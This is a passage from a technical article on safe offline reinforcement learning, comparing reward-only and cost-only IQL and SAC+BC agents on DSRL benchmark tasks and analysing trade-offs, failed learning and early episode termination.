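Many algorithms, including IQL, train two Q-functions and use the smaller estimate to reduce overestimation (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This is cautious for reward but optimistic for cost. If two networks put the cost of an action at 10 and 30, for example, the algorithm uses 10. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) uses the smaller estimate for reward but not for cost, because it would tend to underestimate cost. If the code negates the costs first, the smaller of −10 and −30 is −30, so the algorithm uses the higher cost, as intended.

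### When recorded actions cost the same

If all the recorded actions in a state have the same Qᶜ, then V equals that value and every cost advantage is 0. Each action gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the IQL cost agent imitates the data, choosing each action in proportion to how often it was recorded in that state. This too follows from the formula, and it differs from the exact cost-minimiser in the previous section, which could break ties in any way.

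The courier's four options show how much reward this can save. Suppose the recorded couriers chose each option equally often and β is 1. One delivery doesn't affect the next, so differences in Q equal differences in immediate reward or cost.

| Option | Reward | Cost | Share, reward agent | Share, cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 42% |
| Footpath | 2 | 0 | under 0.1% | 42% |
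| Long route | 6 | 1 | 2% | 15% |
| Shortcut | 10 | 5 | 98% | 0.3% |

Over ten deliveries, the reward agent averages a reward of about 99 at a cost of 49, almost the same as the exact reward-maximiser's. The cost agent averages a reward of 18 at a cost of 1.7. Some of that reward comes from the long route, which the soft weighting hasn't eliminated. With β = 3, the cost agent's reward falls to about 11 and its cost to 0.2. Its reward stays above 10 however high β is, because the agent keeps splitting its deliveries between waiting and the footpath. If the recorded couriers had used the footpath four times as often as they waited, its reward would stay above 16.

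On CarGoal1, the car often has no hazard within reach, and its next action then makes little difference to future cost. If the recorded cars were heading for the goal at those moments, an IQL cost agent will tend to do the same, even though it wasn't trained on the reward for getting there. This would help explain why the IQL cost agent earned 11.84 on that task, not far below the reward agent's 13.68. In practice, the network's estimates of Aᶜ are never exactly equal across actions. With β = 3, an error of 0.2 in an estimate changes the action's weight by a factor of about 1.8, so noise alone can distort the imitation.

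Imitation can also make the two agents more alike for a less desirable reason. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that the exponential weights are always positive, so training can make every recorded action more likely, good or bad. In continuous tasks, almost every recorded state is unique and comes with one action, so a flexible enough network could memorise all the pairs and become an ordinary imitator. If both agents did this, they would behave alike whatever their signals.

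High weights can let a few recorded actions dominate training, so Kostrikov and colleagues cap each weight at 100. At β = 3, the cap applies to any advantage above about 1.5.

### SAC+BC: scoring the policy's own actions

SAC+BC has two parts, a *critic* that learns the Q-function and an *actor*, which is the policy. Chemingui and colleagues train each actor to maximise

E[ Q(s, ã) − α log π(ã|s) − (ã − a)² ]

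where a is the recorded action and ã is an action that the policy itself produces in the same state. The reward agent uses Qʳ as Q, and the cost agent uses −Qᶜ.

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value. The second favours randomness. The average of −log π is the policy's *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads its choices widely, and α sets the weight on entropy. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes soft actor-critic as ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus added to the reward. The third term, the behaviour-cloning part, penalises the squared distance from the recorded action.

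The template is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* by adding the same penalty to another algorithm, TD3. Removing the penalty lowered performance on nearly all their datasets. The exceptions were some datasets that consisted of random behaviour.

A simplified case shows how the objective separates the two agents. Leave out the entropy term and let the action be a single number, the force on the wheels. Suppose that the recorded force averages 0.2 and that the estimated Q-value changes by g for each unit of extra force. The best action is then

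ã = 0.2 + g/2

If more force raises both future reward and future cost at a rate of 1, the reward agent has g = 1 and uses a force of 0.7. The cost agent has g = −1 and uses a force of −0.3, in reverse. An actor trained on Qʳ − Qᶜ has g = 0 and stays at 0.2. The reward and cost agents split as they do in the IQL example, but here they move away from the recorded average instead of choosing among recorded actions.

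If the recorded forces all lay between 0 and 0.4, both SAC+BC agents would now be outside the data, but an IQL agent would stay within that range. It might still choose an action that no car had taken, because Kostrikov and colleagues use a bell-shaped policy centred on a single action, which training sets to the weighted average of the recorded actions. If half the cars passed a hazard on the left and half on the right, with equal advantages, the centre would be straight ahead. So the claim that IQL only reweights recorded actions is only approximately true unless the policy can represent any probabilities.

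How strongly the penalty restrains an agent also depends on the scale of Q. Doubling every cost would make g = −2 for the cost agent and change its force to −0.8. Fujimoto and Gu noticed this problem with reward. For actions between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per action component, but Q can be any size, so they multiply Q by 2.5 divided by its average absolute value. The SAC+BC objective above has no such factor, so the same penalty may hold one agent close to the data and barely restrain the other.

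### How extrapolation misleads SAC+BC

In the force example, the slope g was correct everywhere. A real critic can learn the slope only where the data contain different forces in similar states, and it extrapolates elsewhere. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. It attributes them to missing data, to too few examples of what can follow an action, and to training that concentrates on what is most common in the data, which may differ from what the new policy does.

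The error enters SAC+BC both when the actor shifts toward actions that the critic overrates and when the critic learns from the actor's choices. To update its estimate for a recorded action, the critic adds the recorded reward or cost to the discounted Q-value of the action that the actor would take next. If the critic underestimates the cost of that next action by 5, the target for the recorded action is 4.95 too low, and later updates carry the error back to earlier actions. An unfamiliar action can therefore distort the value of a familiar one that came before it. IQL avoids this because its target uses V(s′), which depends only on recorded actions.

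Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this can be without an imitation penalty. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same growing dataset from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first agent controlled the robot, while the second learned only from the recorded data. The second agent did worse in every trial. They also trained an agent on a million steps of expert data. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

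An action whose reward the critic overestimates may earn little and still incur a high cost, because nothing in the reward agent's objective discourages cost. On CarGoal1, the SAC+BC reward agent averaged a reward of 2.23 and a cost of 89.15, both worse than the IQL reward agent's. This result is consistent with overestimation but doesn't establish it as the cause. Critic errors lead a cost agent to favour actions whose cost is underestimated, so it can still incur cost despite being trained only to avoid it.

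Extrapolation can also help. Park and colleagues compared IQL's weighted imitation with an actor that maximises Q under an imitation penalty, much like SAC+BC's. The second method matched or beat the first in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walker with varied but poor data, it scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99, though both learned their value estimates in the same way. The second method did better because it could move beyond the recorded actions towards those with higher estimated value.

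That comparison measured only reward, and its critics learned from recorded actions without any influence from the actor. In SAC+BC, the actor's choices do affect the critic. This suggests that letting the actor's unfamiliar actions shape the critic is the greater danger, and that choosing actions slightly outside the data during policy extraction is often worthwhile if the critic is reliable.

### What each update leaves out

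Chemingui and colleagues describe the SAC+BC reward agent's result on CarGoal1 as "a reckless pursuit of rewards" and the cost agents' behaviour as conservative. These words reasonably describe what the agents do, but neither agent is trained to seek risk or caution. The reward agent's losses include the reward r but not the cost c, so replacing every cost in the dataset with a random number and retraining with the same random seed would produce exactly the same reward agent. Likewise, replacing every reward would leave the cost agent unchanged.

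The reward agent's cost on CarGoal1 comes from where the hazards happen to lie, and the cost agent gives up reward only where the actions it estimates to be lowest-cost happen to earn less. All this applies to agents with separate networks. When the two policies share layers, as in the main version of CAPS, training on either signal also changes layers that the other policy uses.

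## How far apart do the two agents land across 38 tasks?

Chemingui and colleagues ran separately trained reward agents and cost agents on all 38 DSRL tasks, with both IQL and SAC+BC, and reported each agent's average reward and cost per episode. These agents share no network layers, unlike the policies in the main version of CAPS.

### CarGoal1

With SAC+BC, the CarGoal1 reward agent had a normalised reward of 0.06 at a cost of 89, and the cost agent had −0.10 at a cost of 0. With IQL, the reward agent had 0.34 at a cost of 26, and the cost agent had 0.30 at a cost of 9. The IQL agents were much closer together, differing by 17 in cost and 0.04 in reward, compared with 89 and 0.16 for the SAC+BC agents.

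The SAC+BC reward agent is reckless, exceeding all three of the task's cost limits, while the IQL reward agent exceeds only the tightest. The SAC+BC cost agent is overly conservative at all three limits, since the IQL cost agent also stays within them and gets far more reward.

The IQL cost agent learned nothing from the reward signal, yet it earned about five times as much raw reward as the SAC+BC reward agent at about a tenth of the cost. The two SAC+BC agents are therefore not the two ends of a reward-cost frontier. Most of the SAC+BC reward agent's cost brought no reward.

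The IQL agents were not on the frontier either. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) introduces FOCAL, an offline algorithm that learns from both reward and cost. It pushes its policy towards higher reward in states it estimates to be safe, and towards fewer violations in states it estimates to be unsafe. On CarGoal1, with a cost limit of 10, FOCAL had a normalised reward of 0.61 at a cost of about 8, which is more reward and less cost than either IQL agent had. This shows that the IQL cost agent is overly conservative at a limit of 20, because a policy within that limit can earn at least twice its reward. Comparing it with the IQL reward agent could not establish this.

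We can reasonably compare these scores across papers because Liu and colleagues keep each task's reference rewards the same, whatever subset of the data an algorithm learns from. Small differences still mean little, though. The two IQL agents' rewards differ by 0.04, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.06 in FOCAL's reward on CarGoal1 across three training runs. The difference in the IQL agents' costs is easier to trust.

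CarGoal1 is also unusual. Among the IQL pairs, the difference in reward was smaller only on PointPush2 and on two tasks where the cost agent earned more than the reward agent.

### Counts over all the tasks

Under the expected pattern, the reward agent should exceed the tightest standard cost limit, the cost agent should stay within it, and the reward agent should earn more reward than the cost agent. That limit is a raw cost of 20 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10 in the other two families. The last column of the table counts the tasks that meet all three conditions.

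| Algorithm and family | Tasks | Reward agent exceeds the limit | Cost agent stays within it | Reward agent earns more | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| IQL, Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| IQL, MetaDrive | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| **IQL, all tasks** | **38** | **36** | **31** | **36** | **28** |
| SAC+BC, Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
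| SAC+BC, Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| SAC+BC, MetaDrive | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| **SAC+BC, all tasks** | **38** | **25** | **36** | **31** | **22** |

With IQL, the pattern holds in full on about three quarters of the tasks. In most of the exceptions, the cost agent went over the limit, sometimes barely. On AntRun, for example, its cost was 10.28 against a limit of 10.

The SAC+BC total is lower mainly because of MetaDrive. SAC+BC's reward agents never exceeded the cost limit there, but their episodes lasted only 16 to 42 steps on average and earned almost no reward, so the low cost reflects failure rather than caution. In the other two task families, the full pattern holds on 22 of 29 tasks with SAC+BC and 21 of 29 with IQL.

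The IQL reward agent exceeds the tightest cost limit on 36 tasks, the middle one (40 or 20) on 30 and the loosest (80 or 40) on 17. Its median cost across tasks is about 3.5 times the tightest limit, so that limit would have to be raised about fourfold for the agent to meet it on most tasks.

At the loosest limits, every IQL cost agent is within the limit, but on 20 tasks the reward agent is too and earns more, which makes the cost agent overly conservative. On another 17 tasks, the reward agent is still reckless. The only remaining task is SwimmerVelocity, where the cost agent earned more. Some of these classifications depend on tiny differences, such as a raw reward of 1.73 against 1.34 on PointPush2.

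Chemingui and colleagues give no measure of spread for these results, but the decimals suggest how many runs were averaged. In Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, the SAC+BC costs are all multiples of 0.05, as expected from averaging whole-number costs over 20 episodes. The IQL costs are consistent with an average over 60 episodes. Since the standard evaluation uses 20 episodes per training run, the SAC+BC figures probably come from one run per task and the IQL figures from three. The counts are therefore more reliable than any single SAC+BC score.

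### The size of the gap in reward

Averaged over the 38 tasks, the IQL reward agent had a normalised reward of 0.59 and the cost agent 0.27, a gap of 0.32. With SAC+BC, the averages were 0.23 and −0.04, a gap of 0.27. The average gaps were similar, although on CarGoal1 the gap was four times as wide with SAC+BC as with IQL. Without MetaDrive, where neither SAC+BC agent learned to drive, the average gap was 0.29 for IQL and 0.36 for SAC+BC.

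The algorithms differ more in how much reward their cost agents keep. The SAC+BC cost agent had a normalised reward of zero or less (to two decimal places) on 30 of the 38 tasks, compared with three for the IQL cost agent. It also had a cost of exactly zero on 22 tasks, compared with four for IQL. This fits IQL's tendency, not shared by SAC+BC, to imitate the data wherever recorded actions have about the same cost.

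The gap also varies between families. With IQL, it averaged 0.17 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.41 in MetaDrive and 0.60 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. A gap can be small because neither agent achieves much of the task, even when reward and cost conflict. On CarButton1, for instance, the IQL agents scored only 0.07 and −0.03.

The next table shows four tasks with very different gaps between the two agents. Each entry gives normalised reward, then raw cost. FOCAL's results use cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym, which are half the tightest standard limits for those benchmarks.

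| Task | IQL reward agent | IQL cost agent | SAC+BC reward agent | SAC+BC cost agent | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.34 at 26 | 0.30 at 9 | 0.06 at 89 | −0.10 at 0 | 0.61 at 8 |
| BallCircle | 0.95 at 60 | 0.15 at 5 | 0.87 at 61 | 0.00 at 0 | 0.55 at 0 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1.00 at 188 | 0.85 at 0.12 | 1.60 at 976 | −0.10 at 0 | 0.95 at 0 |
| CarRun | 0.97 at 9 | 0.83 at 0 | 1.01 at 79 | 0.22 at 0 | 0.83 at 0 |

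### BallCircle: a wide gap with both algorithms

In BallCircle, a ball earns reward by moving clockwise around a circle, and earns more when it moves fast and close to the boundary. It incurs cost when it leaves a safe zone. The two reward agents behaved almost identically, earning a reward of about 0.9 and incurring a cost of about 60 in a 200-step episode. The cost agents gave up nearly all of that reward.

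Much of this conflict comes from the layout. Ji and colleagues describe the equivalent tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where two or four marked walls restrict the circle to a smaller region. A policy that follows the whole circle earns high reward but leaves that region, and so incurs cost, on every lap.

On all eight of DSRL's circle tasks, the IQL reward agent exceeded even the loosest limit. Its reward averaged 0.56 higher than the cost agent's on these tasks, compared with 0.25 higher on the other 30.

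The best policy within BallCircle's cost limits lies between the two agents in reward, but above the straight line that joins them on a plot of reward against cost. FOCAL had a reward of 0.55 at no cost, while the IQL cost agent had 0.15 at a cost of 5. The IQL cost agent therefore missed at least 0.40 of reward that was available at no cost, half of the 0.80 gap between the two IQL agents. The loss was larger on the Bullet-Safety-Gym task CarCircle, where the IQL reward agent had a reward of 0.95 at a cost of 92, while the IQL cost agent had 0.05 and FOCAL had 0.71, both at no cost.

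The widest IQL gap was on BallRun, which sends the ball down a corridor. The reward agent scored 1.19 at a cost of 92 in an episode of only 100 steps, and the cost agent scored 0.11 at a cost of 0.

### HalfCheetahVelocity: a speed limit

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged body that learns to run along a straight line. *ProSh* (2025) describes the reward in the velocity tasks as proportional to forward progress, and the speed limit as half of the maximum speed that the agent reached in training. Ji and colleagues define the cost of each step as

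c = 1 if |v| > v_limit, and 0 otherwise

where v is the speed along the line. The cost of an episode is thus the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends above the limit.

Under this definition, running faster adds reward but changes the cost only when the agent crosses the speed limit. An agent already over the limit can speed up without adding cost, and an agent that runs just below it for a whole episode still has a perfect safety score.

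The IQL agents came close to this. The reward agent spent about 19 per cent of its steps above the limit and had a normalised reward of 1.00. The cost agent exceeded the limit about once in every eight episodes and had a normalised reward of 0.85. It therefore gave up 15 per cent of the reward and reduced cost by more than 99.9 per cent. Reducing cost by an amount equal to the tightest limit lowered normalised reward by about 0.14 on BallCircle, but by less than 0.02 on HalfCheetahVelocity.

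Two other velocity tasks followed the same pattern. On Walker2dVelocity, one IQL agent scored 0.91 at a cost of 197, and the other scored 0.78 at a cost of 3. On AntVelocity, they scored 1.00 at a cost of 209 and 0.84 at a cost of 0.2. FOCAL scored 0.95 at no cost on HalfCheetahVelocity, which suggests that even the small loss of reward there was mostly unnecessary.

On the same task, SAC+BC produced the widest gap in the set. Its reward agent scored 1.60, about 60 per cent above the best recorded run, and spent almost 98 per cent of its steps above the limit. The IQL reward agent only equalled the best run. SAC+BC can choose actions outside the data, which ruined many of its other policies but apparently helped here, although all the extra speed was above the limit.

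The SAC+BC reward agent also earned about 1.7 times as much reward as FOCAL. That is plausible if the speed limit is half the agent's maximum speed, since an agent at full speed would cover about twice as much ground as one at the limit. A policy that obeys the limit probably can't earn most of this extra reward, so this part of the gap looks like a real trade-off.

The SAC+BC cost agent scored −0.10, so it made little or no forward progress. It incurred slightly less cost than the IQL cost agent (0.12 fewer steps per episode) but earned 0.95 less normalised reward. FOCAL's zero-cost policy confirms that avoiding cost did not require standing still.

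### CarRun: almost no conflict

In CarRun, a car drives down a corridor between two safety lines and incurs cost if it crosses a line or exceeds a speed limit. The IQL reward agent scored 0.97 at a cost of 9.2, just under the tightest cost limit of 10. It was therefore not reckless at any standard cost limit, even though it had no information about cost.

The cost agent earned a reward of 0.83 at no cost, 0.14 less than the IQL reward agent's 0.97. The trade-off itself is only 0.04, because COptiDICE, which learns from both signals, earned 0.93 at no cost in Chemingui and colleagues' comparison of algorithms. A car gains little by crossing the lines when the path that earns the most reward runs straight down the middle of the corridor.

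With SAC+BC, the reward and cost signals in the same task seem to conflict severely, because the reward agent scored 1.01 at a cost of 79 and the cost agent scored 0.22 at no cost. The SAC+BC reward agent's reward was 0.04 higher than the IQL reward agent's, and its cost was 70 higher. The distance between a pair of agents also depends on the training algorithm, so it can't measure how much a task's two signals conflict.

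The IQL reward agent met the tightest limit on only one other task, CarPush1, where the car pushes a box to a goal. Its normalised reward there was just 0.21, so its cost may have been low because it made little progress rather than because reward and cost don't conflict on this task.

### Removing one signal in robot manipulation

All these results come from DSRL. *SafeDojo* (2026) provides separate evidence from robot arms, which must pick up and place objects without touching an obstacle. Its policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

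SafeDojo starts with a policy trained on collision-free demonstrations, then improves it inside a learned video simulator. The policy proposes 16 movement sequences, and the simulator predicts what the camera would record for each. One network estimates task success from the predicted images, and another, the safety head, estimates the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. Training favours sequences with a high Aʳ − λAᶜ, where Aʳ and Aᶜ measure how far a sequence's estimated reward and cost are above the average of the 16. The weight λ adjusts during training according to a cost limit.

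An ablation, which removes one component at a time, tested this on the single task of picking up a bowl from between a small dish and a plate and placing it on the plate. The full method completed the task in 60 per cent of episodes, and in 48 per cent it did so without a collision. Removing the safety head lowered the rate of safe success to 38 per cent, while removing the task reward lowered both rates to 3 per cent.

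The starting policy had completed this task in 20 per cent of episodes, so training on safety alone destroyed most of its skill. The result resembles that of the SAC+BC cost agents, which earned almost nothing on most tasks even though an imitation penalty pulled them towards useful recorded behaviour. The ablation can't show that the arm became safer, because safe success requires completing the task. An arm that never moves scores zero, just like an arm that hits the obstacle every time.

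Unlike in the usual DSRL pattern, removing the safety constraint also lowered task success. *SafeDojo* attributes this to collisions that block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target object out of place. Many shortcuts in this task raise cost and reduce reward, so some attention to cost helps the arm earn reward.

Changing the initial value of λ had a similar effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased task success from 46 to 74 per cent and safe success from 38 to 58 per cent, while raising it to 0.6 reduced them to 36 and 26 per cent. Both measures rose and fell together, whereas along a frontier a gain in safety would come with a loss in task success. This suggests that the initial weight mainly affected how well training worked. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so λ had little time to move away from a poor initial value.

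In tests on real robots, WoVR came closer to the reckless extreme. This method, which trains in a learned simulator without an explicit safety constraint, completed 66 per cent of trials across five tasks, but only 22 per cent without touching the obstacle. SafeDojo completed 76 per cent, and 70 per cent without contact. Each figure covers 50 trials. Unlike the ablation, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety signal, because the two methods differ in more than their use of cost.

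## When is a poor result a trade-off, and when is it failed learning?

A policy with low cost and low reward may have given up reward to avoid cost, or it may have learned badly. Its two scores alone are not enough to tell which, but a comparison with other policies for the same task often is.

### A criterion for trade-offs

Policy A *dominates* policy B if

R_A ≥ R_B and C_A ≤ C_B

and at least one of the inequalities is strict. A trade-off exists between two policies only if moving from one to the other gains on one measure and loses on the other, so that neither dominates. On BallCircle, moving from the IQL cost agent to the IQL reward agent gains 0.80 in normalised reward but adds 55 in cost, which is a trade-off. On HopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, there was none. The IQL cost agent had a reward of 0.35 at a cost of 1.2, and the reward agent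 had 0.34 at a cost of 146, so the cost agent is the better choice whatever price we put on cost.

The agents that Chemingui and colleagues trained separately show a trade-off on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks with IQL and on 28 with SAC+BC. These counts use raw totals and treat even the smallest difference as real.

Another check is to compare the two agents on each one's own objective. No policy can earn more reward than a perfect reward agent or incur less cost than a perfect cost agent. The reward agent has therefore failed at its own objective if the cost agent earns more reward, and the cost agent has failed at its own if the reward agent incurs less cost. With IQL, each agent failed this check on two tasks. With SAC+BC, the reward agent failed it on seven tasks and the cost agent on one. Both agents train on discounted totals, which could explain a small difference in the wrong direction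 but hardly a large one.

A pair of agents can pass both tests and still have learned badly. On PointGoal2, where a simple robot steers to goals among hazards, the SAC+BC reward agent had a reward of −0.05 at a cost of 73, and the cost agent had −0.13 at a cost of 0.45. The reward agent had 0.08 more reward and about 72 more cost, so this is formally a trade-off. But the IQL cost agent dominates the SAC+BC reward agent, with a higher reward of 0.16 at a lower cost of 13. We should therefore compare a poor policy with every other policy trained from the same recordings. If one of them dominates it, the data allowed a better result.

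The next table applies this to seven poor results. Each entry gives normalised reward, then raw cost. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is an algorithm that generates actions to match a target reward and a target cost.

| Task | Poor result | Score | A policy that dominates it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | SAC+BC reward agent | −0.05 at 73 | IQL cost agent | 0.16 at 13 |
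| CarPush2 | SAC+BC reward agent | 0.01 at 140 | IQL reward agent | 0.12 at 29 |
| AntVelocity | SAC+BC reward agent | −0.78 at 0 | SAC+BC cost policy, shared layers | 0.69 at 0 |
| DroneCircle | SAC+BC cost agent | −0.29 at 37 | IQL cost agent | 0.20 at 0.2 |
| SwimmerVelocity | IQL cost agent | 0.33 at 75 | CDT, with a limit of 10 | 0.66 at 10 |
| Walker2dVelocity | SAC+BC cost agent | −0.01 at 0 | SAC+BC cost policy, shared layers | 0.79 at 0 |
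| MetaDrive easy-dense | SAC+BC cost agent | −0.02 at 1 | IQL cost agent | 0.19 at 0.8 |

Comparing a policy with known policies can show that it is below the frontier, but not that it is on it. A policy that no known policy dominates may still be far below the frontier, because nobody may have trained a better one yet.

### Reward agents that earn little

PointGoal2 uses the same reward as CarGoal1, so a negative total means the robot moved away from its goals more than towards them. It had plenty of time, since episodes end only at the 1,000-step limit, according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation. The IQL reward agent also had a cost of 73, but its reward was 0.49. An agent could therefore earn about half of the reference range at that cost, while the SAC+BC agent earned nothing.

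CarPush2, where a car pushes a box to a goal, is similar. This pattern is common with SAC+BC. Its reward agent exceeded the tightest cost limit on 25 tasks, and on 12 of them its normalised reward was 0.10 or less.

These agents are reckless in the sense defined earlier, because they exceed the limit and their training left cost out. But they got hardly any reward, so "reckless" is misleading if it suggests that they took risks for the sake of reward. A robot that wanders among hazards without reaching its goal would also have high cost and low reward.

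Neither "reckless" nor "overly conservative" properly describes the results on AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. The SAC+BC reward agent got a reward of −0.78, far below the reference minimum, and incurred no cost. The cost agent also incurred no cost and got a slightly higher reward, −0.64. Caution can't explain the reward agent's low reward, because cost played no part in its training. The agent still technically meets the definition of "overly conservative", since it stays within every limit and gives up reward that the limits allow.

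Chemingui and colleagues attribute the result to the actor's influence on SAC's critic. They note that separate actors lead to different Q-functions, and argue that sharing layers between the two policies stabilises the updates. With shared layers, the SAC+BC reward policy had a reward of 0.97 at a cost of 31 on the same recordings. This rules out the task and the data as the obstacle, but the explanation remains unconfirmed because they don't report how accurate the Q-functions were in either case.

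Algorithms that include cost in training can also fail this way. In the DSRL results of Liu and colleagues, BEAR-Lag and CPQ, which learn from both reward and cost, each had a reward of −1.01 at zero cost on AntVelocity. The standard deviation rounded to zero over 180 episodes, even though these covered three cost limits and three training runs. Both results count as safe in DSRL.

### Cost agents that don't avoid cost

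On DroneCircle, the drone version of BallCircle, the SAC+BC cost agent had a cost of 37, compared with 13 for the reward agent. Part of the difference comes from episode length, since the cost agent's episodes averaged 147 steps and the reward agent's 65. But the cost agent also had a higher cost per step (0.25 against 0.20). It received less reward as well, so the reward agent dominates it.

The cost agent's policy is unsafe because it exceeds the cost limits of 10 and 20. It was trained only on cost, so this is a failure to learn its objective rather than reckless reward seeking. Avoiding cost was possible, since the IQL cost agent kept its cost to 0.2 for almost the full 300 steps.

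Liu and colleagues suggest that underestimating cost makes algorithms too risky and overestimating it makes them too conservative. This applies to algorithms that compare their estimates with a limit. A cost agent makes no such comparison, so only the order of its estimates matters. If two actions have true future costs of 5 and 12, an agent that estimates them at 0 and 7 still picks the right action, even though both estimates are too low. An agent that estimates them at 5 and 3 picks the wrong one. If estimation error caused the DroneCircle result, it must have changed the order of the estimates. The imitation penalty could also have contributed by holding the drone close to recorded behaviour that incurred cost.

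In SwimmerVelocity, where a jointed body swims under a speed limit, the IQL cost agent had a reward of 0.33 at a cost of 75, and the reward agent had 0.20 at a cost of 57. These results meet the trade-off criterion, but each agent did worse than the other on the signal it was trained on, so both failed. For comparison, CDT had twice the cost agent's reward at about an eighth of its cost.

The cause probably lies outside the value estimates. Chemingui and colleagues note that IQL learns the same Q-functions whether or not the policies share layers, yet with shared layers the cost policy's cost on this task fell from 75 to 29. The difference therefore likely comes from the step that turns values into a policy, or from chance.

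DroneRun, where a drone flies down a corridor, is the other task on which the IQL cost agent incurred more cost than the reward agent (39 against 23). The cost agent also earned less reward. The SAC+BC cost agent incurred no cost there, so a zero-cost policy exists.

### Cost agents that end the episode

Some episodes end before the time limit, for example when a robot falls. Cost is never negative, so each further step can add to the total but can't reduce it. Suppose that an episode can last H steps and the agent is considering whether to end it after step T. The costs up to that point are the same either way, so it only has to compare

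cost of ending = x

cost of continuing = E[c_(T+1) + … + c_H]

where x is whatever the task charges for ending. Ending early is cheaper whenever x is below the expected cost of the best way to continue. If x is 0, ending is never worse than continuing, and it is strictly better if some later cost is unavoidable.

The courier's day works the same way. If even waiting at the depot had a cost of 0.1 per parcel, the cost agent would incur a cost of 1 by staying there all day. If it could go home at no cost, it would leave before the first delivery.

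#### Falling over

The SAC+BC cost agents' episodes lasted an average of 7 steps on Walker2dVelocity and 25 on HopperVelocity, out of a possible 1,000. Both agents had zero cost and almost no reward. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation refers readers to Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, for details of the robots. According to Gymnasium's documentation, a hopper's episode ends by default when the robot is "unhealthy", which usually means it has fallen.

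Chemingui and colleagues report totals and episode lengths but not what ended each episode. The short episodes and the documented rules suggest that these robots fell. Only speed incurs cost, so falling adds none, and x is 0.

Walking slowly also incurs no cost. With shared layers, the SAC+BC cost policy walked for all 1,000 steps at zero cost, with a reward of 0.79. Falling at once and walking below the limit are therefore equally good for a cost agent. The agent that fell after 7 steps did as well as possible on its objective, and the fault lies in the objective, which does not include staying upright.

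We can't conclude that the agent learned to fall, because a policy with no reason to balance would probably fall anyway. The SAC+BC reward agents' episodes were also short, averaging 89 steps on Walker2dVelocity and 199 on HopperVelocity.

Falling may also explain why the IQL cost agent dominated the IQL reward agent on HopperVelocity. The reward agent spent about three quarters of its steps above the speed limit, and its episodes ended after 195 steps on average. The cost agent earned a third as much per step but lasted 593 steps on average. Avoiding speed seems to have kept it upright for longer, so it earned slightly more in total.

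#### Crashing and parking

By default, MetaDrive ends an episode when the car crashes or leaves the road, and gives a cost of 1 and a final reward of −5. DSRL may use different settings, but its scores fit these rules. On the easy-mean task (easy roads, average traffic), the SAC+BC cost agent lasted 18 steps, with a cost of exactly 1.00 and a raw reward of −4.30. A car would get these scores if it earned 0.70 by driving forward and then crashed or left the road.

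The SAC+BC cost agent also had a cost of exactly 1.00 on six of the other eight driving tasks, where its episodes lasted between 21 and 311 steps. On the remaining two, easy-sparse and medium-mean, its episodes lasted the full 1,000 steps at zero cost.

Its raw reward on easy-sparse was −4.16. Its cost was zero, so the car did not crash; it probably rolled back a short way and then stood still. The SAC+BC reward agent's episodes on this task lasted 16 steps and had a cost of 1, which suggests a crash. Its reward was almost the same (−4.17), so reward alone is not enough to tell whether a car crashed or stood still.

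Crashing was a mistake even for an agent whose only objective is to minimize cost. Ending the episode at a cost of 1 makes sense only if continuing would incur a cost above 1, and a parked car on easy-sparse incurred none. Parking might be less safe on tasks with heavier traffic, but on easy-dense, which has the heaviest traffic, the IQL cost agent lasted 794 steps at an average cost of 0.84, so even driving incurred less cost there than a certain crash.

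Discounting makes this mistake easier to make. With γ at 0.99, a crash counts for 0.83 of its cost when it is 18 steps away, but only 0.04 when it is 311 steps away. At 311 steps, a small error in the critic could hide the difference between crashing and parking.

The parked car on easy-sparse minimised cost, and its low reward is part of a real trade-off. The IQL cost agent earned 0.29 more in normalised reward on that task at a cost of 3.2, well within the tightest limit of 10, so the parked car is overly conservative at every standard limit.

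#### Why a crash can count as safe

DSRL's normalised cost does not account for episode length, so a short episode can look safer than it was. On easy-mean, the SAC+BC reward agent had a cost of 3.25 in 39 steps, which is within the tightest limit, and the IQL reward agent had a cost of 53 in 728 steps, which is far above the loosest. But the SAC+BC agent's cost per step was slightly higher (0.083 against 0.073).

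If DSRL keeps MetaDrive's default rules, a car can incur a cost for crashing or leaving the road only once per episode. A policy that drives off the road in every episode would then have a normalised cost of 0.1 at the tightest limit and count as safe. In effect, the limits would restrict only speeding, the other source of cost in these tasks.

CPQ may have learned to do the same thing. In Liu and colleagues' results, its normalised cost averaged 0.06 over the nine driving tasks, close to the 0.058 that a raw cost of 1 gives when averaged over the three limits. Its reward was negative on every task. Liu and colleagues don't report CPQ's episode lengths, so this too is an inference.

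### Early endings in other kinds of learning

The underlying problem is that learning algorithms usually treat everything after the end of an episode as worth zero. An agent therefore prefers to end the episode if it expects continuing to be worth less than zero.

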